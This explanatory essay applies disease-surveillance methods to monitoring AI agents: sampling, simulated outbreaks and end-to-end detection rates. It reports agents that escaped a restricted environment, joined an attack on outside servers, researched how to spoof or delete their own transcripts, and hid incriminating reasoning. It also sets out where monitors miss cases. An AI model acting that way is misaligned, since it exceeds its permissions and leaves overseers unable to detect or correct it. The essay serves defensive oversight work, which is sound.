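Suppose a bad prompt makes agents misbehave in 30% of runs. Reading 20 runs that used the prompt produces about five correct flags, and the chance of getting none is less than 1%. If nothing is wrong, reading 20 runs produces two or more false flags only about 2% of the time. Checking all four links this way takes 80 reviews. If the only confirmed cases are false ones, and one occurs every five days, these checks use less than 1% of the review budget. The organization can therefore run them after the first confirmed case, without declaring an alarm.

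There are two exceptions. If a new model version misbehaves in one run in 1,000, a sample of 20 will almost certainly miss it, so checking runs that share a model version means reading many more of them. And if an odd but harmless prompt caused the original false flag, it may cause false flags in all the related runs too. A person should read a few of those runs before treating the cluster as proof.

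Message partners would have been an especially good lead in the Hugging Face intrusion. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. If reviewers had confirmed one attacker and then read five random trajectories from other agents on the board, they would have had about a 96% chance of recognizing another. Without that lead, they would have had to review about 5,600 random trajectories for the same chance of finding an attacker.

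Contact tracers in public health look for people whom a patient may have infected and for the person who infected the patient. Tracing backwards is especially useful when a few individuals cause most of the spread. Suppose one affected agent in ten leads 13 others to misbehave and the rest lead none. An affected agent then causes 1.3 further cases on average, but any agent that picked up the misbehavior from another must have picked it up from one of the spreaders. Reviewers who find that spreader can then find the other 12 agents it led to misbehave.

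Agent logs can record contacts more completely than people remember them, provided the logs show which files each agent read. But reviewers should copy the logs at once and not rely on records that the agents could change. METR reports that the agents on the message board extensively researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts.

Anthropic's investigation shows the value of searching more widely for other effects of a known cause. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times*, reports that the company's initial review of 141,000 transcripts missed an incident that it found when it scanned about 481 million. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had collected login credentials from real outside systems. All four known incidents had the same root cause, a misconfigured test environment.

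Finding no further cases is only weak evidence that a problem is contained, especially if AI models do the searching. In *How good are slop vestigators*, the best model averaged 51.5% on a score based mainly on how many known findings it covered. GPT-6 Astra did worse than the researchers expected, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better investigator.

### Why follow-up cases don't count as random ones

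Reviewers choose follow-up trajectories because they are likely to be cases. Suppose 2,000 random reviews find one real case, and its links lead to 99 more. If an analyst counts these as 100 cases in 2,099 reviews, the estimate is almost 48,000 cases a day. The random sample alone gives 500 a day, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

The statistician Steven Thompson (not the Thompson of the auditing pilot) worked out in 1990 how to use both kinds of reading in one estimate. In his method, adaptive cluster sampling, reviewers start with a random sample. Whenever they find a case, they read all its neighbors, which might be every run that used the same folder. If any neighbor is a case, they read its neighbors too, until they find no more cases.

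The analyst then weights each connected group of cases by its chance of discovery. If reviewers start with one trajectory in 500, a group of m cases has a chance of about

1 − (1 − 1/500)^m

of containing at least one of them. For 100 cases, the chance is 18%. The analyst divides 100 by 0.18, so the group adds about 550 cases to the estimate, not 48,000.

This works only if reviewers follow every link to the end and the links run both ways, so that either of two connected cases leads to the other. Shared folders link cases both ways, but messages do so only if reviewers also check who sent messages to each case. A large outbreak could also use up the day's budget before reviewers finished. A simpler method is to label each case as random or follow-up when selecting it, and to estimate prevalence from the random cases alone. The daily counts that feed a CUSUM should also exclude follow-up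 cases, or a thorough investigation of one old problem will look like a new rise in misbehavior.

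## Testing the design before relying on it

A monitoring design combines a sampling rule, screens, reviewers and an alarm rule, and a weakness in any of them can let misbehavior spread. An organization can't judge the whole design by waiting for real outbreaks, because it may have only one or two a year, and chance strongly affects how soon reviewers find each one. Health agencies have the same problem, so they test their systems on simulated outbreaks.

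### Adding simulated outbreaks to real records

The tester takes real records, such as daily emergency-room visits, and adds the cases an outbreak would produce. According to *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods*, the main reason to simulate outbreaks is that the tester knows exactly when each one began and how many cases it added. The real records still contain the weekday patterns, holidays and odd spikes that cause false alarms.

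*A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) used records from nine emergency departments in and around Seattle. The researchers created 310 outbreaks with shapes taken from historical epidemics, each lasting 1 to 32 days and adding 5 to 50 cases in total. They inserted each outbreak into four kinds of daily count, starting on every other day of 2004, which made 226,920 test series. They then ran six detection methods, each set to raise an average of one alert per 100 days on the unaltered records.

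The best method, which allowed for weekdays, seasons and holidays, detected 54% of the outbreaks, and the worst detected 34%. The best method detected 85% of outbreaks when the normal count was about 2 a day, but only 28% when it was about 60. It detected a one-day jump from 35 cases to 70 in 84% of tests, and a jump from 35 to 55 in 46%. None of the methods reliably detected small or slowly building outbreaks, which people are most likely to overlook. For agent monitoring, the lower detection rate at higher normal counts is another reason to remove false flags before counting anything.

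Some of the detections were due to chance, since a system that ignored the data and raised one alert per 100 days would raise an alert during more than a quarter of 32-day outbreaks. Testers can allow for this by running the system on the same records without the outbreak and counting the alerts.

A single score can't describe a system's performance. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) found that one method used in England had the fewest false alarms, while another detected more outbreaks and typically found them two to three days earlier. Testers should therefore record the probability of detection, the delay, the number of cases at detection and the false alarms. *Using GIS to create synthetic disease outbreaks* notes that delay can be measured in cumulative cases as well as in days. Cases are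 usually more informative for agents, because ten days of slow growth may do less harm than one day of fast growth.

Measures of detection delay have to include missed outbreaks, or a system that detects only large, sudden outbreaks will look fast. *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026) treats the delay for a missed outbreak as infinite. A single miss then makes the average delay infinite and therefore useless, but the median is still usable if the system catches more than half of the outbreaks.

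### A simulation for the running example

An organization can test a design on a computer before paying for any reviews. Each run of the program below simulates one outbreak. It starts with 100 quiet days, which give the alarm rule a normal history, and then repeats these steps for each day:

1. **Create cases.** Start with K = 10 cases. Draw the next day's number from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, with mean g × K + s. For contagion that doubles every two days, g is 1.41 and s is 0. For independent failures, g is 0 and s is 10. For a sudden shared cause, g is 0 and s jumps from 10 to 200.
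2. **Place the cases.** Put each case in stratum A, the 50,000 trajectories from agents with internet access and a shared memory, with probability 70%. Put the rest among the other 950,000.
3. **Draw the sample.** Choose how many of the 2,000 reviews go to each stratum. If a stratum has N trajectories, K cases and n reviews, the number of cases drawn is binomial, with n tries and probability K/N.
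4. **Review it.** Flag each case drawn with probability 80% and each innocent trajectory with probability 1%.
5. **Confirm the flags.** Have a second reader confirm each correct flag with probability 80% and each false one with probability 1%.
6. **Apply the alarm rule.** Give all real cases the same kind, and give each false confirmation one of 20 kinds at random. Raise an alarm when two confirmed cases of the same kind occur within seven days.
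7. **Stop or continue.** If the alarm includes a real case, record a detection and stop. If it doesn't, record a false alarm, clear those confirmations and continue. Count the outbreak as missed if it reaches 10,000 cases a day or lasts 100 days without detection.

*Simulation Study of Surveillance Strategies for Faster Detection of Novel SARS-CoV-2 Variants* draws its daily detections in much the same way, and reports the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the time to detection. The agent simulation should report the same percentiles for the delay, the cases on the day of the alarm and the total cases by then. It should also report the share of outbreaks detected before they reach a chosen limit, such as 1,000 cases a day. Separate runs without an outbreak give the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 runs per design, an estimated detection probability near 90% is accurate to within about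 2 percentage points.

The starting values are optimistic in several ways, so the organization should also vary them:

| Setting | Starting value | Alternatives to try |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor per day, g | 1.41 | 1.10 (doubling every week) and 2 (doubling every day) |
| Spread from each case | Poisson | Negative binomial, so that a few agents cause most of the spread |
| Location of cases | 70% of each outbreak in A | 70% of outbreaks entirely in A, the others entirely outside it |
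| Sensitivity of both readers | 80% for every outbreak | 80% for half of the outbreaks, 10% for the others |
| Second reader's mistakes | Independent | Confirms 11% of false flags because it shares the first reader's mistakes |
| False flags | 1% every day | The organization's own daily rates, including busy periods |
| Time from run to review | None | Two days, or a week |

The program should draw the reviewers' sensitivity once for each outbreak, because reviewers who don't understand a new trick will miss it repeatedly. If it draws a new sensitivity for every case, the misses average out and the design looks safer than it is.

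It also matters whether false flags come steadily or in bursts. In *Individual and population level uncertainty interact*, Arnold, Kong and colleagues (2026) simulated measles surveillance in which other illnesses also caused fevers and rashes. They scored each system by averaging the share of outbreaks it detected and the share of its alerts that were correct. When the other illnesses occurred at a steady rate, systems with imperfect tests scored about 90%, the same as those with perfect tests. When those illnesses came in large waves, systems with imperfect tests scored 80% or less, and more testing didn't solve the problem. A burst of harmless but odd-looking agent work could make agent monitoring less accurate in the same way.

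The programmer can check the simulation against earlier calculations. With the starting values and 2,000 random reviews (100 in A and 1,900 elsewhere), the alarm should come at an average of about 550 cases a day, with a false alarm about every 11 weeks. A two-day delay should double the number of cases. This agrees with the formula in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, which multiplies the expected number of cases by R₀ for each generation of delay. In that study, the simulation's predictions of when 50 US states would detect their first COVID-19 cases were off by an average of about one week.

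To compare two designs fairly, the organization should set their alarm rules so that both produce false alarms equally often. It can also try many thresholds for each design and plot the average delay against the number of false alarms, as *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements Using Markov-switching Fixed-lag Particle Filters* (2025) describes. If one design's curve is lower throughout, that design detects misbehavior sooner on average at every tolerated rate of false alarms.

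### OpenAI's tests and the replay of the intrusion

A simulation uses an assumed value for the reviewers' sensitivity. To measure their actual sensitivity, an organization has to run the monitors it uses on trajectories that contain known misbehavior.

In October 2026, OpenAI published such tests of its layered monitoring system. On recorded incidents, the system's detection rates at three levels of urgency were 79.6%, 90.3% and 91.4%. Even at the highest rate, the system missed about one incident in twelve. Results also differed between reviewer models, so a company that changes its reviewer can't assume the old figures still apply.

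OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face intrusion. In the replay, the monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they compromised an outside system. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the actual attack came eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

The replay shows that the October system can recognize this attack, but it probably overstates how well the system would do against a different one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company improved its monitor's ability to catch the behaviors involved, "using the hindsight of our investigation". That was reasonable, since the company wanted to find every instance. But if the October system benefited from the same lessons, the replay tested it on an attack its developers already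 knew how to recognize.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of incidents of the kinds its developers have studied and 40% of other kinds. Testing it on old incidents would give a score of 95%, but if half of next year's incidents are of new kinds, it will catch only about 68%. Developers can get a fairer estimate by freezing the monitor and testing it on incidents discovered later. They can also leave out one kind of incident, tune the monitor on the others and test it on the kind they left out.

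Recorded incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only the misbehavior somebody noticed. GovAI makes this point about an earlier OpenAI result, in which the monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. That result is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees catch only obvious misbehavior.

A replay also doesn't test whether people would have acted on the alert. An internal team at OpenAI had already noticed the message board, but the leaders who handled the company's security incident in early July didn't grasp its significance. A faster alert helps only if the person who receives it understands it and has the authority to stop the agents.

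### Measuring detection through to human review

OpenAI and Anthropic also use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers write or generate to contain harmful actions. GovAI found that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reached a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a transcript that the first monitor flagged, so the flag rate may be much higher than the share of attacks that reviewers see.

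Suppose an organization's agents carry out 100 attacks, and every stage of its monitoring works fairly well:

| Stage | Share that passes | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectory reaches the monitor | 95% | 95 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 86 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 90% | 77 |
| A person reads it in time to act | 90% | 69 |
| That person escalates it | 85% | 59 |

The organization could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of the attacks it reads, although only 59% lead to a response. Multiplying the stages' percentages is valid only if each one is measured on the attacks that reached that stage. Testing each stage separately on obvious attacks would probably overestimate the overall rate.

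A more direct test is to insert synthetic attacks at the start of the live pipeline, without warning the reviewers, and count how many they escalate. Someone outside the review team needs a list of the attacks so that nobody shuts down a real system because of one. If reviewers escalate 59 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 49% and 69%.

When a problem is growing, losing cases at random does less damage than this total suggests. If 59% of the cases in the random sample led to a response instead of 80%, the average at first detection would rise from 227 to about 300 cases a day, an increase of less than a day's growth. But if reviewers always dismiss a certain kind of misbehavior, more cases of it won't lead to a response. So the organization should report its results by kind of attack as well as in total.

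GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks that the attacks resemble what a misaligned agent might do, because the figures mean little if they don't.

### Why test results expire

Test results apply to the particular agents and reviewers tested, and both change. For example, GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can avoid incriminating itself in its written reasoning. A test on Sol's trajectories could therefore overestimate the sensitivity of reviews of Astra's. New tools and tasks can also change how many innocent trajectories look suspicious.

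A better reviewer can make the whole system worse if nobody adjusts the alarm rule. Arnold and colleagues warn that a new diagnostic test may reduce outbreak detection unless the health agency also changes its testing frequency or alarm threshold. In the running example, suppose a new reviewer model wrongly flags 0.7% of innocent trajectories instead of 1%. The daily CUSUM still uses a baseline of 20 flags, so the drop to 14 would offset part of any increase. Its total would start to climb, on average, at about 9,400 cases a day instead of 5,600, which would delay the climb by a day and a half. If the new model instead wrongly flagged 1.5%, the CUSUM would probably raise a false alarm within a week.

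The organization should repeat its tests whenever it changes the agents' model, the reviewer, the reviewer's instructions or the logging software. Between tests, it can insert a few known cases every day. Twenty a day would use 1% of the review budget and add up to 140 a week. Reviewers with 80% sensitivity would flag about 112 of those. If their sensitivity fell to 70%, they would flag about 98, a large enough drop to notice. Analysts have to exclude these cases from prevalence estimates and alarms. Testers also need to keep writing new ones, because a reviewer trained on the old ones may recognize them without getting better at finding real misbehavior.

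### Figures an outsider should ask for

A regulator, customer or independent evaluator can learn a lot about a monitoring system from six figures:

| Figure | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Coverage | For each type of deployment, what share of agent activity reaches the log, and how much of that do monitors read? |
| Sampling rule | How many trajectories get a full review, how does the organization choose them, and how many does it choose at random? |
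| End-to-end sensitivity | What share of realistic planted cases led to a human response, and which kinds did the system miss? |
| False-alarm rate | How many alarms a year are false, and how many flags does each reviewer handle a day? |
| Delay | How long does it take from the misbehavior to the alarm, and from the alarm to a response, including at night and on weekends? |
| Smallest outbreak reliably found | How many cases a day can a new misbehavior reach before the system has a 95% chance of having detected it? |

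The answers should include the date of each test and the versions of the agents and reviewers. The last figure should also come with a growth rate and an assumed sensitivity. In the running example, an organization that relies on random reviews and can recognize a correct flag at once could report 660 cases a day, assuming the misbehavior doubles every two days and reviewers recognize it 80% of the time. If the organization has never tested whether reviewers recognize unfamiliar misbehavior that often, it should say so next to the figure.
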